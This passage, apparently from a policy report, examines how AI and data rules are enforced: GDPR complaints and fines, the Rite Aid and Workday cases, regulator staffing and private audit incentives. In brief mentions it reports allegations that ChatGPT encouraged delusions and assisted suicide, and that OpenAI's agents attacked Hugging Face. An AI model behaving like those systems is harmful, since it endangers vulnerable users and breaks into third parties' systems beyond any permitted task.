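The longest record of complaints about companies' use of data and software comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Since 2018 it has let anyone complain to a national authority, and it restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement.

Complaints to 15 authorities with comparable records rose by 55% in 2025, to 107,582, after staying between about 50,000 and 70,000 a year from 2019 to 2024. IntoTheMinds (2026), a market research agency, compiled these figures from the authorities' annual reports. The Danish and Czech authorities attribute part of the increase to people using AI to write complaints. Most others have not measured AI's effect.

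AI could help people who lack the time or confidence to write a complaint, but it also removes much of the effort that, in Lupia and McCubbins's theory, makes a complaint more credible. Early figures give this worry some support. In Poland, 91% of the complaints received in 2025 had formal defects. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints, up from 555, but only 133 were admissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026).

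Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters more than the country's size suggests, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases, a 45% increase, and 3,385 of these cases became formal complaints. The commission closed 2,569 complaints that year, but 1,691 of them dated from earlier years, so it closed only about a quarter of the new ones. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reports that the commission was on course for more than 20,000 new cases in 2026. Few of these cases concern high-risk AI. The largest category, 42% of complaints, involves people dissatisfied with an organisation's response to a request for their data. Many of those disputes began with a quarrel with an employer or poor customer service.

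Waiting times vary widely. Denmark's data protection authority took 69 days on average to handle a complaint in 2024. Austria's took more than six and a half years to order YouTube to give a user his data, according to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of noyb, a campaign group based in Vienna. noyb brought that complaint and considered it simple. It often files complaints against large foreign companies, which require authorities in several countries to cooperate, so its experience is probably worse than average. An EU regulation that applies from April 2027 sets deadlines for such cases, though noyb fears that it will add complexity.

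#### How many complaints end in a fine

From 2018 to 2023, about 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025). The figure includes cases that the authorities started themselves. Slovakia had the highest share, at 6.8%, and the Netherlands the lowest, at 0.03%.

The latest figures look similar. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, lists 2,161 fines worth about €1.15 billion. Ireland and France issued only 88 of these fines, but they accounted for nearly nine tenths of the money. The table compares these fines with the complaints that IntoTheMinds counted.

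| Country | Complaints received in 2025 | Fines in 2025 | Fines per 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 6,604 | 190 | 28.8 |
| Spain | 30,931 | 324 | 10.5 |
| Romania | 11,278 | 102 | 9.0 |
| France | 20,150 | 84 | 4.2 |
| Poland | 12,827 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Ireland | 3,385 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Netherlands | 7,465 | 4 | 0.5 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because countries count complaints differently and a fine in 2025 may follow an older complaint or none at all. A low figure also doesn't necessarily mean that complaining is pointless. Someone who complained to get a copy of her file may be satisfied when the company sends it.

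Still, fines are much rarer than in the earlier worked example, where 40% of complaints led to a penalty. If only 1.3% did, the chance of punishment would fall from 1.2% to about 0.04%, and the penalty needed to make compliance cheaper than violation would rise from 8.3 million to about 256 million. This calculation understates deterrence, because many GDPR complaints are trivial or unfounded and an order to change a system can cost a company more than a fine, but a vendor that knows how rare fines are has little reason to fear an individual complaint.

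#### A customer rejected in one minute

An Austrian man applied online for an electricity contract with Unsere Wasserkraft, which welcomed him as a customer and rejected him one minute later because of an "inadequate credit rating". According to noyb's *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, he had to find out for himself that a credit agency, KSV1870, had calculated his score automatically and that the supplier had rejected him on that basis without anyone reviewing the application. When he objected, the agency changed his score enough for him to qualify, but by then he had gone to another supplier.

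noyb filed a complaint for him in August 2024. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found the scoring unlawful and ordered both companies to explain their decisions, as noyb (2025) reports. The authority could build on a 2023 judgment about the German agency SCHUFA, in which the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a company's choice depends heavily on it. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, Hamburg's authority also applied these principles in 2025.

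However, the Austrian ban covered only the complainant's data, so KSV1870 could go on scoring other people the same way until they complained or a broader order stopped it. The decision was also open to appeal.

A complaint can lead to a wider investigation if the authority chooses. When noyb complained about Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company that sells AI-generated reports on people's reputations, the national authority thought that many people might be affected. It closed the complaint and started its own investigation.

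Foreign companies can also ignore a regulator. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of roughly €100 million. noyb reports that the company did not contest those decisions and that the authorities have found no way to enforce them.

### Rite Aid and the Federal Trade Commission

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid began using facial recognition in its American stores in October 2012. The system compared shoppers' faces with photographs of people the company suspected of crimes, and alerted staff to matches. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period it sent more than 900 alerts about a single suspect, from over 130 stores as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. Staff followed customers, searched them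 and accused some of theft in front of other people. They searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC said that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black or Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

Rite Aid shoppers knew at once that staff had wrongly accused them, but they could not tell why. The FTC alleged that the company did not tell shoppers about its facial recognition system and discouraged staff from doing so. Reuters exposed the system in July 2020, and Rite Aid switched it off. According to the company, the FTC began investigating only afterwards.

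The FTC filed its case in December 2023 with a proposed settlement, which took effect in early 2024. It barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required the company to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. It included no fine or compensation. The settlement came more than 11 years after Rite Aid first used the system, and journalists had done more than the regulator to end its use. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, when the ban had more than three years left.

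The FTC's case against Rite Aid may have helped other shops' customers more than Rite Aid's own. The FTC listed what the company had failed to do, such as testing the accuracy of its facial recognition system, checking the quality of its photographs and training staff to expect errors. The settlement does not bind other companies, but their lawyers can read it as a warning.

That warning became weaker in 2025. In its July AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. In December the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It continued to bring cases about deceptive marketing, acting against Workado for exaggerating how accurately its software detects AI-written text and suing Air AI over claims about how much money its customers could make. These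 cases protect people who buy AI products, but Rite Aid's customers did not buy its facial recognition system, and applicants do not buy the software that ranks them.

### The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission

The EEOC received 88,531 charges of discrimination in the 2024 financial year and filed 111 lawsuits, about one for every 800 charges. Lawsuits are only part of its work, because most successful cases end in a settlement or mediation. It obtained almost $700 million for about 21,000 people that year.

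The EEOC's best-known case about automated hiring began when a rejected applicant to iTutorGroup, which hired online English teachers, applied again with the same details but a later date of birth. The company offered an interview. The EEOC sued in May 2022, alleging that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants.

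The applicant's method worked because the alleged rule was absolute. The CV tool's flaw only lowers some scores, so a woman who removed the part-time work from her CV might still miss the top 500. She would need to submit many pairs of applications to find a pattern, and the employer would probably notice them.

The EEOC would now be unlikely to pursue her case. In January 2025 it removed guidance on AI and discrimination from its website. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, and the EEOC followed in September with its memo on closing such charges. Congress had not changed the law, and applicants could still sue, but a change of government was enough to stop the EEOC from investigating these complaints.

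### A lawsuit against the vendor

Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. He filed a charge with the EEOC in 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023.

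In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the case against Workday could continue on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. The ruling matters beyond this case because, if a vendor that serves thousands of employers can't be held liable, each of them might have to answer for the same software. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action that other applicants over 40 could join. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

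The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. Mobley has gained the chance to demand evidence that no applicant could get by asking. He needed lawyers and nearly four years to get from his EEOC charge to the collective action, so his case does not show what an ordinary rejected applicant could do.

### State attorneys general

States can also act when federal agencies will not. In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending model for unfair effects and that the model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. The claim rested on disparate impact, which federal agencies were then abandoning.

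The lawsuits against OpenAI in late 2026 are far larger. Eight states sued on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

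On 16 November California sued over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026). California went to court four months after the attack, whereas the FTC took almost three and a half years to do so after Reuters exposed Rite Aid's system.

This is reactive enforcement at its strongest, with well-resourced public lawyers pursuing a well-known company. But families can see that a relative has died or become delusional, and Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in. A biased ranking tool from a little-known vendor produces no comparably visible harm for an attorney general to react to.

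### Strengths and blind spots

An auditor who tested only KSV1870's score might have judged it accurate on average without learning that an electricity supplier was rejecting people based on the score alone. The complaint brought both companies' conduct before the authority, and investigators with legal powers can demand records from every company involved.

Public rulings can also influence cases elsewhere, which confidential audit reports cannot do. The SCHUFA judgment began with one person's credit score and changed what regulators could demand of credit agencies in other countries. Complaint-driven enforcement places little burden on companies that harm no one, though they must still answer unfounded complaints, which AI has made easier to write.

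Complaints also tend to uncover harms that people can notice on their own. The Austrian customer, the shoppers at Rite Aid and the older teacher could each see that something had gone wrong without statistics on thousands of other people. Mobley's case is closer to the CV tool, but he became suspicious because he had received an extraordinary number of rejections. Most people harmed by a biased tool will see a single rejection that looks much like any other.

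Delays come partly from funding and procedure, which governments could improve. It is harder to stop enforcement from depending on political will. Austria's data protection authority restricted its activities in September 2025 after budget cuts, and the FTC and EEOC changed course without a new law. Governments can neglect mandatory audits too, as happened in New York. But when a product needs a certificate before sale, government inaction delays sales, so companies will press the government to act. Under a complaint system, companies can carry on as before if the government does nothing, and the victims may not know they have a reason to press for action.

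### Making complaints easier to bring

The simplest remedy is to tell people when an AI system has helped to decide about them. The EU's AI Act, which includes a right to complain, will also give some of them a right to an explanation. The GDPR already provides one for certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that a woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment had used her data. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

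Published selection rates would help more with a flaw like the CV tool's than an explanation of one decision would, provided the law defined those rates better than New York's does.

Article 80 of the GDPR also allows organisations to complain on people's behalf. They can afford lawyers and combine information from many individuals. In 2025 noyb asked people in Austria to share the data that the credit agency CRIF held on them. More than 2,400 did so, which gave noyb over 28,000 scores. Its first analysis found that men scored significantly worse than women, and city dwellers worse than people in the countryside. Volunteers are not a random sample, and a difference between groups does not prove that a score is inaccurate or unlawful. But noyb obtained the kind of evidence an auditor would look for without CRIF's cooperation.

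The GDPR's record suggests how much complaint-driven enforcement depends on groups that file complaints. By the count of noyb, a small charity, its cases led to almost 40% of the value of all GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023. It had 20 staff at the end of 2025, filed 21 complaints that year and had 460 cases pending. A complaint system that relies on one charity for its largest results could become much less effective if donors lost interest.

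Whistleblowers have knowledge of a company's own tests that regulators and campaigners lack. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator.

Employees who report take a large risk of retaliation. More than 22% of American workers say that fear of it would stop them from reporting unsafe conditions, according to The Regulatory Review. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. The SEC goes further and pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A similar reward could persuade an engineer at the CV vendor to send the regulator an internal test result showing an impact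 ratio of 0.58. The reward would achieve nothing if the vendor had never run the test, so whistleblower rules work best alongside a duty to measure and keep records.

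## Staffing figures and the shortage of AI expertise

Audits and complaints both depend on public officials who understand AI. Without them, a regulator can't tell a thorough audit report from a worthless one or judge whether a rejected applicant's complaint is justified. The EU is hiring such officials in large numbers for the first time, so its figures are the best evidence of how hard they are to find.

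### Naming the authorities

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 countries had named both, according to a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology. Another 12 had named one of the two or had only drafted or announced plans, and six had named neither. Germany was one of those 12 until 29 July, when the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator of telecoms and energy networks, became the main market surveillance authority and the place to send complaints.

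Members of the public may still not know whom to contact. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight countries, three of which were still awaiting final national adoption. Denmark has had a law naming its authorities since August 2025, yet a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. The 2025 law may not cover every part of the Act, and few Danish applicants could be expected to know that.

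*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, while the law firm CMS counts around 2,000 in the EU (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). The CMS figure presumably includes the many local and sectoral inspectorates that already check products such as toys and lifts. Neither count shows how many of these bodies employ anyone who can test an AI system.

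About two thirds of the countries that Cabas Arráiz mapped are dividing the work among existing regulators. Ireland has given it to 15 of them. A banking supervisor already understands lending, but each of the 15 will also need some AI expertise, and a small regulator may be able to afford only one specialist.

### The AI Office

The Commission created its AI Office in 2024 and planned for it to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had more than 125 staff by about September 2025 and hoped to recruit another 35 before the end of the year. It seems to have missed that target. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later put the total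 at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

The safety unit mainly oversees the most advanced general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its staff slightly below Virkkunen's figure. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 staff between them. Eight think tanks have since asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. A New York Times investigation found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

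The AI Office is adding staff, though perhaps not as soon as the announcements suggest. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) had estimated that the Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, of which the Commission could fill 15 by moving existing staff, leaving the same 38. In July, the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 enforcement jobs to be filled during 2027 if the budget allows. If these are the same 38 posts, most of the new team was not yet in place when the Office's powers began in August.

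Few of these people will ever examine a system like the CV-ranking tool, because national authorities supervise most hiring software.

### Germany, Spain and the Netherlands

At the start of 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur had 3,033 full-time staff. About 34 of them, or 1%, worked on supervision under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act combined, according to the German government's reply to a parliamentary question, *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026). The government could not yet say what qualifications the AI staff would have, because parliament had not passed the law giving the agency the work.

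The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), estimates how many people the federal agencies need. The table shows the estimates for four of these agencies.

| German federal agency | New posts for the AI Act | Yearly staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 33.2 specialist and 9.8 support | €3.7 million for the specialists |
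| Federal cybersecurity office | 13 | €1.5 million |
| Technical service for the security agencies | 8 | €0.9 million |
| Institute for occupational safety | 5 | €0.8 million |

The government thinks it needs these posts, but whether it fills them depends on future budgets. The Bundesnetzagentur's figure works out at about €111,000 a year for each specialist post, which is a budgeting rate and not a salary. The agency also expects to spend €6.3 million a year on things like software, a test environment for companies and a link to the EU's database, which is considerably more than it expects to spend on the specialists.

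States and municipalities bear €33 million of the €49 million yearly cost to German public administration. State authorities will supervise AI that state bodies use, for example in schools. KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) warns that a company selling to schools across the country might have to deal with 16 authorities, and doubts that every state data protection authority can provide the staff. The association represents AI companies, which would prefer one regulator to 16, but it is right that 16 small teams are harder to recruit than one large one.

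Spain set up AESIA, a dedicated AI supervision agency, in 2023. In March 2025 the agency opened a competition for 19 permanent jobs. That November it gave candidates ten more working days to submit their documents (AESIA, 2026). It published the list of successful candidates on 1 July 2026 (AESIA, *Resolución de la Dirección*, 2026). The process took 15 months, during which AI companies released several generations of models.

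The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, shows how complaints can use up a regulator's time. It will help coordinate AI supervision under the government's draft law, but says in its priorities for 2026 to 2028 that the reactive tasks it must perform by law leave too little capacity for investigations on its own initiative. In 2024 it handled more than 7,500 complaints and almost 40,000 data breach reports. In its annual report for that year, it acknowledges that complaints still waited too long and that it had too little capacity to supervise algorithms and AI.

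The authority had an interest in describing itself as short of money, since it was asking for €79 million for 2026 and the national budget provided for €49 million. But any regulator with a fixed budget and a legal duty to handle every complaint would face the same problem, because inspections are the only work it is free to postpone. The AI Act does not require regulators to open a case for each complaint, so an AI regulator could reserve some staff for inspections.

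Other data protection authorities have reported the same difficulty. For a 2024 study, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 staff from the authorities of all 27 member states. Many said their authorities lacked people and money, and that the volume of complaints left little time for other investigations. The interviews cannot show what share of authorities are understaffed, and they took place before the AI Act added to the authorities' work.

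### British and American agencies

The UK has no general AI law, but its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, employs more technical specialists than the AI Office's safety unit. In August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It can't fine companies or order them to change their products. Its researchers mostly study the kind of model that might underlie a CV tool rather than the tool itself.

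Britain's regulators have had less help. In 2024 the government offered them a total of £10 million to improve their understanding of AI, which a House of Commons committee called clearly insufficient. Their resources are also uneven. Ofcom, the communications regulator, says it had around 60 AI specialists in 2025, but it collects fees from the industries it oversees, and most regulators with an interest in software used for hiring or policing have much less money.

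In the United States, agencies were cutting staff while AI use was growing. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the agency's workforce had fallen from about 1,315 to 1,221 since the start of the financial year, and that he aimed to reduce it to about 1,100. The agency's Office of Technology, which helps lawyers investigate software, started in 2023 with roughly a dozen technologists. Congress gave the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, up to $10 million for 2024, whereas its British counterpart began with £100 million.

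### Pay and the other reasons people don't apply

According to Transformer, the AI Office has advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Someone earning $1 million there would take a pay cut of almost 90% to join the Office at the top of its range.

Governments that pay more still can't match those salaries. In 2025 the UK's institute offered some researchers up to about £145,000, including a special allowance for technical skills. The normal pay scale for US federal employees had a maximum of $195,200 that year.

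But a regulator of hiring software doesn't need to compete for people who design frontier models, because a competent statistician can calculate an impact ratio from an employer's records once a lawyer has obtained them. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the AI Office's pay would count as good in almost any other sector. The pay gap matters most for white-box work, such as training a probe to detect altered answers, and for supervising the most advanced models.

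Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates for the AI Office took other jobs during the months-long hiring process. Euronews (2025) reports that the Office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser in May 2025 despite dozens of applications. About four months later, Transformer found that post and the post of safety unit head vacant.

The AI Office can recruit only EU citizens who know two EU languages. Officials also feel pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states, though no formal rule seems to require it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI experts have a European nationality, and that many of those who do move to the United States, or to cities such as London and Paris, instead of Brussels. The UK's institute, in contrast, can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical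 roles.

The AI Office's new jobs are also insecure, with one-year contracts that it can extend to six years at most. A specialist may therefore have to leave just after learning how to run an investigation. Permanent posts like Spain's solve that problem, but governments tend to hire more carefully and slowly when they cannot easily reverse the decision.

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the AI Office posts too. Such rules can require new staff to sell their shares in the companies they will oversee, or restrict where they work afterwards. These requirements put off engineers who were paid partly in shares. Without restrictions, though, an inspector might go easy on a future employer. Senior officials also leave for industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested.

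Computing power seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least for ordinary high-risk systems. The German bill sets aside a one-off €850,000 for the security agencies' technical service, mainly for powerful workstations and analysis software. That would cover much of the computing needed for audits like those Goyal and colleagues simulated, but not for repeated tests of the largest models.

### Whether private auditors can fill the gap

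A law that made every vendor buy an audit would immediately increase demand for AI audit specialists, while the supply would grow only as fast as universities and employers could train more. Supporters of mandatory audits often argue that private firms can supply the expertise that governments lack, and firms can hire faster and pay more. But audit firms will want the same people as the AI Office, whose job advertisement asks for specialists in "AI audit and compliance".

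If an audit takes 30 working days and an auditor works 200 days a year, auditing all 1,000 systems from the earlier cost example once a year would take roughly 150 full-time auditors. Examining one system in five at the same depth would take about 30 public inspectors, nearly as many specialists as the Bundesnetzagentur expects to need for all its AI work. Private audits would cover five times as many systems but would require finding about 120 more experts.

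The fee limits who an audit firm can hire. At 40,000 for 30 days of work, each auditor would bring in about 267,000 a year to cover salary, office costs and profit. That would pay for a good statistician, but not for someone who could earn a million a year at an AI company. Either the firm uses junior staff for the difficult tests or the fee rises well above 40,000.

Private audits reduce the number of experts a government needs, but it still needs some to check the audits. Re-examining 5% of the 1,000 audits would take seven or eight inspectors, and a government that cannot recruit that many is not ready to supervise the 150 experts doing the audits. The inspectors would need to be at least as good as the auditors, because finding the fault in someone else's test is often harder than running the test. Gujarat's auditors improved when someone repeated their measurements, and New York's agency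 missed problems that state officials later found in published audits.

#### Medical device assessors

The notified bodies that assess medical devices expect a shortage. Team-NB, their European association, thinks they may be unable to apply for designation under the AI Act until early 2027, when it hopes the EU and national governments will have adopted the necessary rules. They would then have less than two years to get designated and assess every AI device that requires assessment before August 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks as that deadline approaches and says missing standards will complicate the assessments.

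*Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reports that in October 2025 it had already told the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the Act. It objected that detailed rules on qualifications would force its members to hire many specialists, and asked the Commission to consider compensating them. It also wanted regulators to rely on the checks that medical device assessors have already passed.

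Team-NB's members would profit from easier designation, so its forecast deserves some caution, but they did experience the queues that followed the stricter medical device rules. It is harder to judge whether easier designation is the right remedy, because an assessor that has spent years checking pacemakers may know little about why a diagnostic model works badly for some patients. If governments make designation easier by no longer asking about AI skills, the number of notified bodies will rise without any increase in expertise.

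#### The audits that Illinois ordered

Illinois will need auditors who can examine the most advanced AI models. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, an item in a magazine for accountants, that the state's law describes "a profession that does not exist". That is a slight exaggeration, since a few organisations do similar work, such as METR in its inquiry at OpenAI. But that inquiry covered a single incident, and auditing several developers every year would be far more work.

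The large accounting firms have enough staff to visit every developer each year and long experience with independence rules, but they did little testing of the algorithms when they audited online platforms. Specialist evaluators can test models, but they are small organizations, and many of their staff have worked with or for the companies they would audit. An accounting firm could subcontract the tests to specialists. This would combine their strengths but would not increase the number of people who can run the tests.

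### Remedies and their results

Exemption from normal hiring rules has the most encouraging record. The UK government set up its institute in 2023 outside much of the usual bureaucracy, and within about two years it had its 250 staff, including senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Higher pay and flexible hiring probably helped, but the institute also had more than twice the AI Office's funding, could recruit foreigners, and offered research jobs in a city with many AI companies. It's unclear which of these mattered most, or whether the same researchers would want to spend their days reading a CV vendor's documentation. Some of the institute's hires also came from the AI Office itself, with Transformer finding that at least two people had made that move in 2025.

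Shared expert units make sense where many regulators each need a little help. Germany's law creates a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur and lets authorities consult the EU's panel of independent scientists. Specialists in a shared team can also have colleagues, varied work and a prospect of promotion, which a lone expert at a small regulator lacks. Regulators still have to ask for help, and New York's agency did not ask when it reviewed bias audits.

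A shared unit is also easy to abolish. Since 2014, US government agencies had been able to hire engineers from a shared team called 18F. In March 2025 the government closed 18F and dismissed about 90 people. Agencies that had relied on it instead of hiring their own engineers were left without any.

Temporary appointments bring people in faster, but agencies lose their expertise when the appointments end. In December 2025 the US government announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms, with pay of roughly $150,000 to $200,000 and partner companies that could later recruit them. Most were to modernise government systems, not investigate companies. An enforcement agency using this arrangement would need strict limits on which companies' cases each person could work on.

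Contractors can quickly add capacity for clearly defined tasks, as retired engineers and engineering colleges did in Gujarat. An AI regulator could pay a university to run an agreed set of CVs through a ranking tool. The regulator would still need staff who can write the instructions and recognise a poor result, and it would have to check that the contractor does not also advise the vendor.

Industry fees address a regulator's lack of money more directly than its lack of skills. Under an existing funding law, the companies that Germany's financial supervisor oversees will pay for its work under the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur's AI work depends on a ministry's budget, which politicians negotiate every year. A levy protects a regulator from some of that uncertainty, as it has for the board that inspects American auditors, although politicians still cut that board's budget. Even a well-funded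 regulator cannot outbid a technology company for staff if civil service pay scales still apply.

The newest idea is to let AI do part of the reading. The German government expects AI and better processes to help the Bundesnetzagentur manage its digital work with limited resources. Software could check whether a technical file contains every required document, or compare a vendor's claims with its test data. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much staff time this saves a regulator or how many faults it misses. Even METR's experts were slow to notice some of their AI agents' mistakes at OpenAI, and a regulator that used AI because it had no experts would be less likely to notice such mistakes. A regulator could test the software by planting known faults in some files and having a specialist read a random sample of the files the software had cleared.

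## Proposals for an audit market that is credible and affordable

An auditor who finds a fault can report it and perhaps lose the client, or pass the system and keep the client. A second body could back-check a share b of all audits and the auditor could face a penalty F for each false pass this exposes. Reporting the fault is then more profitable on average if b × F is greater than G, the extra profit from a false pass. If keeping the client brings in 10,000 of profit a year for five more years, G is 50,000. With 20% of audits back-checked, the penalty must exceed 250,000, more than six times the 40,000 audit fee in the earlier cost example.

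Back-checks can also be wrong. If they expose 90% of false passes but wrongly contradict 10% of honest reports, some honest auditors will be penalised too, and the penalty has to exceed 312,500. An honest auditor would then expect to lose 6,250 per audit to mistaken findings and would probably add that to its fee. A regulator can limit this cost by basing penalties only on measurements that anyone can repeat, such as an impact ratio on a stored set of CVs.

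### What each reform does to the auditor's incentive

If the regulator appoints the auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the auditor can't win more work from the client by writing a lenient report. The client could still offer a bribe or a job, but if the auditor's gain from leniency fell to 5,000, a penalty of 25,000 would be enough to deter it, and a small audit firm could pay that. The drawback is that the regulator has to know which auditors are competent to examine which systems.

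Changing who pays for an audit achieves less if the audited company still chooses the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by the regulator, the businesses that buy the AI, and an industry levy as possible sources of funding. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, but this applies only to harms that lead to claims. The women whom the CV-ranking tool wrongly rejects will rarely sue, so the vendor's insurer has little reason to pay for a thorough bias test. A levy avoids this problem. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because the evidence is thin, but they wanted to see progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

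Rotation limits how long an auditor can profit from one client. With a three-year maximum, a false pass at the first audit protects two more years of profit, or 20,000, and a penalty of 100,000 is enough to deter it. However, each new auditor has to learn the system, and a reputation for leniency still attracts other clients. Gujarat had a three-year limit, yet its auditors routinely issued false passes.

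A ban on consulting can remove the largest part of an auditor's gain from pleasing a client, since a firm that hopes to sell a vendor advice worth 200,000 a year has much more than the audit fee to lose. A related rule limits the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor of hiring software could comply by taking on a dozen clients of similar size, but an auditor of frontier models might struggle to find that many.

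Legal liability raises the penalty for a false pass, but auditors pay it only if someone discovers the false pass. If victims uncover 1% of false passes, damages must reach 5 million to deter as well as a 250,000 penalty with 20% back-checks, and few audit firms could pay that much. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if their liability is out of proportion to their fees. They suggest a "safe harbor" that protects auditors who follow good practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains liable.

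Losing a licence hurts established firms most. An auditor that earns 10,000 a year from each of 50 clients would lose 500,000 in the first year. A new firm with three clients would lose 150,000 over five years, which is too little to deter even one false pass. An auditor can also lose its licence only once. Suppose the licence is worth 300,000. One false pass gains the auditor 50,000, but a 20% chance of losing the licence costs it 60,000 on average. Ten false passes gain it 500,000, while the 89% chance that back-checks expose at least one costs it only about 268,000 on average. A regulator that relies on licences alone may therefore deter occasional cheating but not large-scale cheating, which a separate fine for each false report would deter.

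Public reports help outsiders spot weak audits, but they also help a vendor with a faulty product find the auditor with the highest pass rate. The regulator can use the same pass rates to decide which auditors' work to recheck. If it rechecks 40% of the reports from the most lenient auditors, the penalty needed to deter them falls to 125,000.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose private firms that write and enforce rules as well as check compliance. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy these services if the law covered frontier developers. Their system would work as follows:

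1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable disparate impact.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several in each field.
3. The law requires every company in the field to buy from one of them. Companies can choose and switch.
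4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them, under its contract and powers that the government grants.
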